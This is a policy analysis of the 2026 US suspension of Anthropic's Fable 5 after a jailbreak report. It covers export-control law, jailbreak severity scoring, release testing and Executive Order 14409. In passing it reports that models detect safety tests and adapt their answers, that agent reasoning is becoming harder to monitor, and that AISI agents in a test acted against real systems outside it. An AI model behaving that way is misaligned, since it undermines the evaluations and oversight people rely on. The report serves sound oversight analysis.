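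The government's analysis is difficult to assess. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI, the department's AI testing centre, according to S&P Global (2026). Later that month, the technology policy specialist Rasser (2026) wrote in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that it was still unclear whether any third party had validated Amazon's claims.

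### June 14: the security executives' letter

On Sunday, June 14, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, published an open letter asking Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the order. More than 80 security executives and experts signed it at first, and nearly 150 had signed by Tuesday, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signers included people from Google, Adobe, Nvidia and Zoom. They argued that programmers and security teams need advanced AI to find and repair flaws, and that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*).

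Their argument rests on the fact that attackers and defenders begin with the same work. A security team often writes a small program, called a proof of concept, to show that a flaw is real before fixing it. People familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that the company was mainly worried about Fable writing such programs. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, said that the researchers had asked the questions any defender would ask. She thought no fix could stop this without making the model less useful for defence.

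Moussouris had received the report from Anthropic, and many of the signatories worked for companies that wanted the models back. A skill that defenders use may also still help attackers. It matters more whether Fable gave attackers anything they could not already get elsewhere. Stamos, who had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute, said that the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models.

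An administration official told Axios that Fable was treated differently because no other model passed the bar that Mythos had set. Officials and Anthropic could read the same report and disagree completely about the danger because officials considered what the underlying model could do if its safeguards failed, while Anthropic considered what this particular bypass had released.

### Is using a model an export?

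Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. It takes effect at once, without public consultation. The Commerce Department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Several departments review a licence application, but an is-informed letter doesn't necessarily need that review, and Kessler confirmed that this one had not gone through it.

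The law firm Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds for the Commerce Department's controls in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department had never used this power before, according to an export control expert quoted in the Reuters report *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Dawn, 2026). The second is a regulation that requires a licence when goods might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown finds that the models' reported hacking abilities give that fear some factual basis, but it finds no precedent for applying the regulation to every foreigner in the world.

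The deeper dispute is over whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner uses its model. Sending the model's weights abroad would clearly be an export. Giving them to a foreign engineer in California would probably count too, because the law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. An ordinary user receives the model's answers but not its weights or source code, and the model stays on Anthropic's servers.

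The Commerce Department's past opinions favour Anthropic on this point. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it advised that people who use software remotely are not receiving an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to bring remote use under export control. Members would have had little reason to pass it if the department could already control remote use.

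The first of the government's two possible replies is that access gradually gives away the technology through distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. But the *Harvard Law Review*'s *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the deemed-export rule leaves out object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can laboriously work backwards from it to the source code. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make giving access to a model a release.

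The other reply is that some of a model's answers are controlled technology because they contain information people need to use cyberattack tools. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, law professor Rozenshtein (2026) finds this arguable and calls the government's legal framework at least plausible. He adds that fear of certain answers would justify a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters did not work, which was the point in dispute. The *Harvard Law Review* essay objects that Lutnick's letter named the models and never mentioned particular answers.

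Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that the order exceeded the government's legal authority. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls a week later.

Even if the order was lawful, it did not fit the problem, because a jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal, whom the order did not cover. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI board member, called export control "very poorly suited" to the purpose because it cut off allied governments just when they were supposed to be using the model for cyberdefence (*Financial Times* article carried by The Irish Times as *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, 2026).

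### June 15 to July 1: how the models came back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend, and they met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday, June 15. Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. According to press accounts, officials were insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts say no company can build. Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, took a larger role as the discussions became more technical. A US official told Axios that the company tried to prove it had already resolved the issue, but that CAISI and the NSA judged its changes insufficient and asked for more.

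On Friday, June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, which also let Anthropic's foreign employees use the model. Lutnick kept the right to change the list of approved organisations at any time. Fable stayed offline. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards but came back first because the government trusted the people who would use it. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day, but only to partners the government had approved.

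Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic published its test results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

| What Anthropic tested | Result |
|---|---|
| Could weaker models find the same vulnerabilities? | Yes. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 were among those that could. |
| Could they write the same demonstration of an attack? | Yes. All eight models that Anthropic names could do it, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5. |
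| Does the new filter stop Amazon's technique? | It blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. |
| What does the filter cost? | It wrongly flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure. |

The comparison supports Anthropic's claim that the bypass added little risk. Anthropic ran the tests itself, but anyone with Amazon's report could easily check the claim by giving the same tasks to the other models. The tests covered only what Amazon reported, so they cannot show how far a skilled attacker might have taken the technique. The 99% figure also applies only to this technique, not to future jailbreaks.

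When the new filter blocks a request, the system sends it to Opus 4.8, which by Anthropic's own account could find the same vulnerabilities. Either the blocked requests were never very dangerous, as Anthropic argued, or the fix sends some dangerous requests to another model that can also fulfill them. Either way, the filter probably did more to settle the dispute than to protect anyone.

Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary of a government assessment, and it seems to conflict with the US official's account that CAISI had rejected the first changes. Both could be true, since safeguards can be strong overall and still have a gap that testers want closed, but outsiders would need CAISI's own findings to know.

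In return, Anthropic accepted three conditions, which Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, citing a letter seen by Reuters:

- to look for security risks in its models and address them
- to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- to report malicious activity to the government

Lutnick could bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. According to its own post, Anthropic promised government testers expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a shared scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is.

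None of the three conditions sets a block rate, a deadline or a test that would show whether Anthropic had complied. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) objects that the two sides settled the matter in private letters and published no standard for what triggered the order or what satisfied the government. It warns that companies may become less open about vulnerabilities if openness leads to recalls. In this case, the worldwide shutdown came within days of Amazon's researchers doing what good testers should do.

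Members of Congress sent letters asking for the missing rules. On June 18, four House members from both parties asked whether Anthropic had received the facts behind the concern and a chance to address it (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). On August 3, five senators asked how the administration would tell an isolated jailbreak from a repairable flaw or an unacceptable capability, and how a company could rebut or appeal a finding. They gave officials 30 days to answer (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026).

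### Did Anthropic fail to fix a flagged risk?

The administration can build much of its case on Anthropic's own warnings. The company had said that models of this class were too dangerous to sell without strong safeguards, so it was responsible for any weakness in them. The investor that reported the weakness had at least $13 billion in Anthropic and no obvious wish to damage it. Officials could not find out in one afternoon how extensive the weakness was, and a pause over the weekend would have done far less harm than a serious attack on a bank. The person reassuring them also ran a company that was preparing to go public. Anthropic blocked the technique within three weeks, so a repair was possible all along, and according to the US official, it took government testers to get one that was good enough.

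Anthropic can answer that it never had a fair chance to make the repair. A company can switch off a model in 90 minutes, but it can't train and test a new filter in that time, so the choice between fixing and withdrawing was in effect an order to withdraw. Officials gave Anthropic no written finding to answer and no standard to meet, and they left several other models on sale that could do what Amazon had reported. Once Anthropic knew what the government wanted, it made the repair, though it still thought the finding was minor.

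The public evidence suggests that Anthropic declined to withdraw Fable, not that it failed to fix the model. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the risk was, and they had no procedure for settling the disagreement before the deadline. Amodei had proposed one in June, in an essay that Rozenshtein quotes. He wrote that government should be able to block a model if third-party assessment found "unacceptable risks", with protection against arbitrary decisions. The government blocked Fable that month without publishing an assessment.

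Anthropic still handled the flag poorly in one respect. It knew about the technique before the government called and could have offered a stopgap, such as blocking more coding requests while it investigated. The accounts in Politico, Axios and *Fortune* mention no such offer. Officials don't seem to have asked for one either, although it would have addressed their immediate concern without cutting off every user. Unlike Kestrel's developer, Anthropic had no workable deadline and no known test to pass, so its conduct on June 12 is weak evidence of how a developer would behave if it had both.

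## Why officials who are not specialists find release decisions hard to judge

The officials who met on June 12 to decide what to do about Fable 5 included the Treasury Secretary, the White House chief of staff and the National Cyber Director. Such officials often decide technical matters, but they can usually ask an agency that has seen hundreds of similar cases. No agency has that much experience with frontier models, and a report about such a model can mislead even a careful reader. The official who received the Kestrel flag, an able administrator with no background in AI, would face the same problems.

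### Alarming output and added risk

An official who reads that a jailbroken model found a serious flaw in software used by thousands of companies can't tell from that alone whether attackers have gained anything. In July 2026 Anthropic illustrated the problem with Log4Shell, a real flaw in a common piece of logging software that let attackers take over servers. The same answer from a model would have given attackers a powerful new capability in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but would give them nothing today, because every security scanner already detects it.

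She therefore needs a baseline to compare the model with, and specialists haven't agreed on which one to use. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body run by the large developers, called the choice of baseline an open question in its *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025).

News that a jailbreak got past a filter can also sound worse than it is, because developers set their filters to block many harmless requests. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable into four groups:

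| Group | Examples | What the filter should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits (programs that use a flaw to break in), testing a network by attacking it | Block, until Anthropic can better confirm who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, block a large share |
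| Benign | Debugging, installing security updates | Allow |

Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless requests as a safety margin. A wide margin makes it harder to get a dangerous request through by disguising it as a harmless one. It also means that a jailbreak can get past the filter without releasing anything dangerous, so an official who hears that "the safeguards failed" should ask which kind of request got through. The answer may be debatable. Anthropic described the Amazon findings as routine defensive work, but they included code demonstrating an attack, and Anthropic itself lists exploit development as high-risk.

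Even a working exploit is only part of an attack. Josh Kamdjou, who runs the email security company Sublime Security, told Bloomberg Government that there is a "huge delta" between understanding a vulnerability and carrying out an operation that achieves something.

### What a test leaves out

The Kestrel flag reported that the best open-weight model never broke into the hospital software in 40 attempts. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would still have about a 13% chance of failing all 40 (0.95 to the power of 40 is about 0.13), but an official might conclude from the result that the open-weight model can't do it. A criminal who let a model with that 5% success rate try 200 times could expect about ten break-ins.

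More attempts would narrow this uncertainty, but they wouldn't show what the model could do with better prompts or tools. Ziosi and colleagues note that a frontier model's capabilities depend on how people prompt it, which tools they connect to it and which larger systems they build around it. Testers try to draw out a model's best performance, a process called elicitation, but they have limited time, and attackers can keep trying for months after the release. Someone may also build better tools later that make the model more dangerous, even if its developer doesn't change it.

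Tests can also exaggerate danger. Kestrel's 22 successes came on a copy of the software that nobody was defending. A real hospital might have staff who notice the intrusion, or it might have older software that is easier to break into. The official can't tell from the score which of these matters more, so she needs someone who knows how hospitals run their networks as well as someone who knows AI.

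### Models that recognise tests

A model that detects a test may behave better during it than in ordinary use. OpenAI says its newer models can often detect when someone is testing them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

If a model can detect that it is being tested, its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Similarly, a food inspector whom every cook recognises learns mainly how cooks behave during inspections. This ability doesn't show that the model has deceived anyone, because a model can detect a test without changing its behaviour.

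A bad test result is more reliable than a good one, but an official without training is likely to treat them as equally solid. If Kestrel breaks into hospital software during a test, it is capable of doing so, whether or not it recognized the test. If it refuses, evaluators now also have to find out whether it always refuses or does so only when it detects signs of a test.

Testers can respond by making tests more realistic, since odd data or unconvincing replies from a simulated tool can reveal that a model is being tested. But realism can also be dangerous. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a test of hacking skill in which AI agents had internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents used that access to act against real people and systems outside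 the test. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened its control of internet access, added live monitoring, and resumed most of its testing around October 1. Tighter controls make such tests safer but may also make them easier to recognise.

If tests before release become less reliable, monitoring after release matters more. Developers often have a second AI system watch what an agent does and read the reasoning the agent writes as it works. UK AISI's post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) reported that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening in the models the institute tests before release. The research paper behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reported that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. A developer's promise to catch problems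 after release is therefore less reliable than it was a year ago.

### Safeguards that sometimes fail

No developer has the unbreakable safeguards that officials reportedly wanted in June, and imperfect ones differ greatly. The testing company Gray Swan measures how likely a single jailbreak attempt is to get help with chemical weapons. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the figure at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

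Both numbers look small, but attackers can try again. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, at least one of 50 attempts would succeed about 51% of the time at the lower rate and 95% of the time at the higher one. In practice, attempts are not independent, because a method that fails once will probably fail again. A developer that is watching can also close the account long before the fiftieth attempt. A failure rate is therefore of little use to officials unless they also know how quickly the developer would notice the attempts.

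Non-specialists may find the cost of an attack easier to use. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a July comparison of how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held up, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. An official can understand that figure without knowing how a filter works, but she would still have to ask what the attacker gets for the money.

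Requiring a stricter filter can also hinder legitimate work. The filter that Anthropic added to settle the June dispute blocks more harmless coding requests, including some from people repairing the software that officials want to protect. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) describes the field of safeguards as nascent, so officials have few established figures for how much protection they should expect in return for a given amount of inconvenience.

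### Evidence from interested parties

An official who can't judge a report will ask someone who can, and most of those people have a stake in the answer. The developer wants to launch, while a rival may gain from a delay or may stay quiet because its own model has the same weakness. In June the warning came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and builds its own models.

Independent testers have fewer conflicts of interest, but developers control much of what the testers can see and say. Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, writes that developers listen to outside findings but dispute their severity, set their own timetables for repairs and don't guarantee to act. OpenAI and Anthropic, the only frontier developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, pay rewards for findings about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers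 must be accepted into the programme, sign a confidentiality agreement and submit their findings for grading against criteria they can't see. They can't then tell outsiders without the company's express consent, so the best-informed people may be unable to answer an official's questions. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for many developers before release, so he knows the system well but also depends on the developers' cooperation.

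Officials can lose access to this evidence if they use it badly. In June, a cyber law expert speaking anonymously to Bloomberg Government asked why a developer would keep cooperating voluntarily if it believed the government had taken drastic action based on inaccurate tests.

### Deciding within hours

Testers can answer some of these questions in an afternoon. They can repeat the reported jailbreak, then give the same tasks to a few publicly available models. If those models do equally well, the jailbreak probably adds little risk. Anthropic published a comparison of this kind after the June suspension, too late to affect the decision.

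In a few hours, officials can learn what the reported jailbreak did, but they must guess what a cleverer version might do. Learning whether the same technique works on other, more dangerous tasks takes much longer. Even the long outside testing of Fable had not settled whether a universal jailbreak existed, so nobody could have ruled one out in an afternoon.

Officials can't hire experts at short notice either. In September 2026, the United States cyber defence agency, CISA, had about 250 prospective employees waiting for security clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). The agency was rebuilding after staff reductions the year before.

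### Why most alarms can be false

When a problem is rare, a reviewer who is usually right can still be wrong most of the times she raises an alarm.

Suppose that 2 of every 100 reported jailbreaks are severe, and that a reviewer recognises 90% of the severe ones but wrongly raises an alarm over 20% of the rest. These figures are invented, but a busy official with no technical training might not do this well. Out of 1,000 reports, 20 are severe and she catches 18 of them. She also raises an alarm over 196 of the 980 that aren't severe. Only 18 of her 214 alarms, about 8%, are right.

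In general, if *p* is the share of reports that are severe, *c* the share of severe ones that the reviewer catches and *w* the share of the others that she wrongly flags, then:

share of alarms that are right = *cp* / (*cp* + *w*(1 − *p*))

Because nearly all the reports are harmless, *w* matters far more than *c*. The table shows the results for the same 1,000 reports with different reviewers.

| Reviewer | Severe jailbreaks caught, out of 20 | Wrong alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
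|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 20% | 18 | 196 | 8% |
| Catches all, wrongly flags 20% | 20 | 196 | 9% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 2% | 18 | About 20 | 48% |
| The official (90% and 20%), then a specialist who checks her alarms (90% and 2%) | About 16 | About 4 | About 80% |

Making the official more vigilant barely helps, but cutting her false alarm rate to 2% raises the share of correct alarms from 8% to 48%. A specialist's check raises it further, provided that the two reviewers don't make the same mistakes. However, the pair miss about four severe jailbreaks, compared with two for the official alone.

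These results depend on how rare severe jailbreaks are among the reports that reach her. If 20% of reports were severe, 53% of the untrained official's alarms would be correct. A warning deserves more weight than a stranger's email if a large company's researchers have already examined it and the company's chief executive brings it to the government in person.

An 8% chance of a severe jailbreak may still justify some action, such as asking a developer to block a category of requests for a weekend. But if every alarm led to a worldwide shutdown, about eleven of every twelve shutdowns would be over jailbreaks that weren't severe.

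### A scale for rating jailbreaks

In June 2026 developers and governments had no shared system for rating the severity of jailbreaks. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, and published a fuller draft in early July. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that the partners modelled it on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws.

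The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each step to be several times more serious than the one below. A reviewer scores the jailbreak on four questions and adds up the scores:

- **Capability gain:** how far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? Help that speeds up experts scores higher than help that is useful only to beginners. Unreliable answers lower the score, because the attacker still needs the skill to pick out the good ones.
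- **Breadth:** on how many kinds of target or attack does the same trick work? A trick that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization:** once someone knows the trick, how much effort and skill with AI models does it take to produce a working attack?
- **Discoverability:** how easily can an attacker get hold of the trick? A public trick gets full marks.

If the capability gain is zero, the reviewer stops and rates the jailbreak CJS-0. This rule removes many false alarms with little effort, because a reviewer can often establish that the gain is zero by giving the task to other models.

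The table below shows two of several examples that Anthropic rated, with the levels reported in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026). The minor one involves SQL injection, a well-known attack that inserts database commands into a web form. The reasons in the table apply Anthropic's definitions.

| Question | Model gives an SQL injection example found in common tutorials | Publicly shared prompt disables safeguards across many kinds of attack |
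|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, because anyone can look it up | High, if the model can speed up experts |
| Breadth | Not needed | High, because it works on many tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | Not needed | High, because users only have to paste the prompt |
| Discoverability | Not needed | Full marks, because it is already public |
| Level | CJS-0 | CJS-4 |

Cases in between are harder to judge. The Kestrel jailbreak would score high on capability gain, since Kestrel does in 50 minutes what takes a skilled person three days. Its breadth is uncertain, because the tester tried only hospital software. One tester found it in six hours, which suggests that criminals could too. Yet under Anthropic's draft, its discoverability would score zero if a trusted reporter kept it confidential, even though that wouldn't stop someone else from finding it.

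A reviewer also has to decide what counts as an existing tool. If a rival's model gives the same dangerous help after a $300 jailbreak, it isn't clear whether that help should count as already available. If it does, one company's poor safeguards would make jailbreaks of every other company's models look less severe.

The total sets a minimum level, which reviewers may raise but not lower. The draft suggests raising it if the jailbreak exposes a major new flaw in widely used software, is unlikely to be fixed soon, or can be combined with another jailbreak to do more damage. Kestrel's reviewers might raise their rating because hospitals are involved. This rule protects against underestimating a danger, but a reviewer who scores a minor jailbreak too high can lower the level only by revising the individual scores.

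The scale covers hacking but not help with biological or chemical weapons. It also includes no guidance on what a government should do at each level. Anthropic promised to start temporary countermeasures as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe kind, such as one that attackers were using to devastate power grids or banks. A shared scale would have let officials and Anthropic argue in June about a particular score, such as breadth, but they could still have disagreed about whether that score justified taking the model offline.

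The Frontier Model Forum proposed what appears to be the next version in November. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that it rates a jailbreak's capability gain, its scope and how easy it is to deploy. The Forum's board members come from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Frontier Model Forum, *Annual Report FY24 FY25*, 2025). At least four of these companies also worked on the earlier draft. No company or government appears to have formally adopted the new version yet. If they do, officials will have a common vocabulary written by the companies they have to question.

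### The argument for keeping government out

Some critics conclude that government shouldn't make release decisions at all. Two of them argued this in May 2026, when the White House was considering a rule, modeled on drug approval, that new models be "proven safe" before release.

In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, written for the free-market American Enterprise Institute, Lyons (2026) doubts that government could certify an AI model as safe. He separates risk, where people can estimate the odds, from uncertainty, where they don't know what might go wrong. Researchers can measure a drug's dangers because its chemistry is fixed, but a language model has billions of parameters and an almost endless range of possible inputs and uses. Even developers, who have full access to their models, can't predict or remove errors such as invented facts. Lyons argues that a certificate would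 give the public false confidence, and that the cost of getting one would favour large companies over start-ups. He would rely on developers, who know their models best and have reputations to protect, and on lawsuits when harm occurs. He cites Anthropic, which held back Mythos without a government order.

In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, Castro argues that once companies need permission to release a model, officials will turn technical decisions into political ones. He suggests that the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic would have gone very differently if the government could have held up all of the company's commercial releases. He also argues that reviews would be slow, and that foreign developers would keep releasing models in the meantime. Safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years,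 while new AI models appear every few months.

The June suspension, a few weeks later, supports part of Castro's case, because officials who were already feuding with Anthropic published neither their evidence nor their standard. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that by August the White House had announced a framework for evaluating frontier models but was not releasing it publicly. When the standard is secret, it is hard for anyone to tell whether a judgement is technical or political.

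### Developers are uncertain too

Lyons' argument about uncertainty applies to developers as much as to officials. If nobody can predict how a model will fail, the company that launches it can't either, and its confidence that the launch is safe deserves as much suspicion as a government certificate. Ziosi and colleagues found no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of frontier AI. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), published by the developers' own Frontier Model Forum, acknowledges that companies can find it hard to set danger thresholds for hacking and to judge whether a model has crossed them.

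Drug regulators also make decisions with incomplete knowledge. They approve medicines whose rare side effects appear only after millions of people have taken them, and they keep monitoring after approval. An official deciding on Kestrel likewise doesn't need to certify that the model is safe in every use. She has to decide whether a known jailbreak still works, which specialists can test, and whether the remaining danger is tolerable.

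The developer's knowledge still gives it an advantage, and Lyons is right that Anthropic recognised the danger of Mythos without being told. But one company's restraint is weak evidence about the rest of the industry. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that leading developers' frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who decides. Lawsuits help mainly after someone has been harmed, which is too late for the worst dangers.

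### Staff and budgets

Governments can hire specialists, and even Castro wants Congress to give more money to CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. Britain has gone further. In 2023 it put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became AISI, which now tests leading models before release. Specialists make mistakes too, as AISI's accident with the AI agents shows, but the institute found the mistake, published an account of it and changed its methods.

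CAISI has much less money. Congress gave it $10 million for the 2026 financial year, out of $1.85 billion for its parent agency, according to the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). A share of a government loan brought its total to about $15 million. The think tank IFP estimated that even a limited centre, able to run basic evaluations and write basic standards, would need $26 million a year. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican who sponsors a bill to give the centre a permanent legal basis, put the figure close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. His bill passed the House Science Committee in June, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported.

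The centre's problems go beyond money. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July, three months after he was selected (PYMNTS, *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*, 2026). In November the Associated Press called the centre "tiny" and reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). By then it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Another version of the story adds that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, 2026).

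The United States could have an expert body that advises officials independently of politics, but in late 2026 it doesn't. Several groups support building one. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with President Trump, asks Congress to fund the centre better and protect its work from political turnover. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) asks governments to invest in the expertise needed to interpret test results reliably. More staff would reduce false alarms, but they would do less about political pressure unless the law also protected the specialists' findings from interference by the people who receive them.

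### How much risk to accept

Specialists can estimate how likely Kestrel is to help someone shut down a hospital, but they can't settle whether helping software companies repair their products faster is worth that risk. The answer depends on how much people value the benefit and who would bear the harm. Much of the harm would fall on patients, who have no say in the developer's decision.

The industry's own forum accepts part of this point. Its 2025 report on thresholds says deciding on acceptable trade-offs "requires inclusive public discourse". *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) goes further and objects that companies now decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. It proposes that federal agencies publish a scale of hazard levels with required safeguards for each, as they already do for nuclear sites and laboratories that handle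 dangerous germs. Independent examiners would check whether a developer had met the requirements.

Under such a scheme, elected officials and agencies would set the acceptable level of risk in advance, with time to hear from hospitals, security teams and developers. The official with the Kestrel flag would then only have to ask the specialists whether the model met the published level and how sure they were, instead of deciding in one afternoon how much danger the country should accept.

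## Government testing before release in the United States

On June 2, 2026, ten days before officials shut down Fable 5, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a procedure for testing new models and gave agencies until August 1 to work out the details. Developers may submit a model for testing, but the order gives the government no power to block it. The administration still got OpenAI to delay its next launch by asking, and it kept the detailed rules secret once they were finished.

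### What the order set up

In May, officials drafting the order disagreed about how far it should go. One option was a formal government review of new models. Some officials preferred to give the government first access without letting it stop a release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public* recounts early reports that the government might want models 90 days before launch. The final order asked for access no more than 30 days before launch.

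The full text appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The procedure has four steps:

1. The Treasury, the NSA, the cyber defence agency CISA and other bodies develop classified tests of hacking skill and set a threshold.
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is building passes the threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other senior officials, and a model that passes becomes a "covered frontier model".
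3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The terms must protect the developer's secrets and guard against leaks by insiders.
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, with the aim of strengthening the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

Section 3(c) adds that nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model.

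The 30 days run until the model goes to trusted partners, not until its public release, and the order doesn't limit how long the partners may have exclusive access. Suppose a developer planned to start selling a model to the public on day thirty, gave it to the government on day one, and the government used all 30 days. Only the partners would get the model on day thirty, and the public would get it at a later date that the order doesn't specify.

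The order is vague about what happens after a bad test result. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", and developers have no duty to fix what officials find. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, broadly welcomed the order. In Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, their colleague Theo Bearman wanted the detailed rules to set clear expectations for how companies would act on findings before passing a model on.

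One advantage of putting the NSA in charge is that it knows how foreign hackers work and can compare a model with methods that civilian testers never see. But the law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets secret criteria, and that the public gets no chance to comment on them, although it usually does for federal standards. Foreign developers may also hesitate to hand a model to an American spy agency.

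The order also covers only hacking. Bearman wanted the threshold to include chemical, biological and nuclear dangers and the ability to automate AI research. His colleague Joe O'Brien wanted the NSA to consider models that companies use internally and never intend to release. The 30-day window doesn't help with these models because it is counted back from a release.

### How OpenAI staged GPT-5.6

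OpenAI's GPT-5.6 has the fullest public record of any model the government has reviewed before release. It came after the order but before the detailed rules, and two weeks after the government forced Fable 5 offline.

On June 24, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the US government wanted the company's next model to go first to a short list of trusted partners, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). He said officials would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". The request grew out of conversations with two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy. Stan describes it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

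OpenAI complied on June 26, announcing that it had previewed its plans and the model's capabilities to the government and was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request. Altman called this "bad news" on social media because the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. OpenAI also said it didn't believe such a process "should become the long-term default" (RANE, *From Laissez Faire to Licensing*, 2026), but that cooperating was the best way to reach wider access.

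On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch by OpenAI, so the restricted stage lasted about twelve days. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, treats this as the moment when government approval of public releases became a formal practice.

How much control officials had over individual customers is less certain. Altman told his staff that the government was approving them one at a time, but OpenAI said publicly only that it had told the government about the partners' participation. In July, a White House official denied that the government approved releases at all. Even without a formal veto, a company that had just seen a rival lose its best product might treat an official's silence as a refusal.

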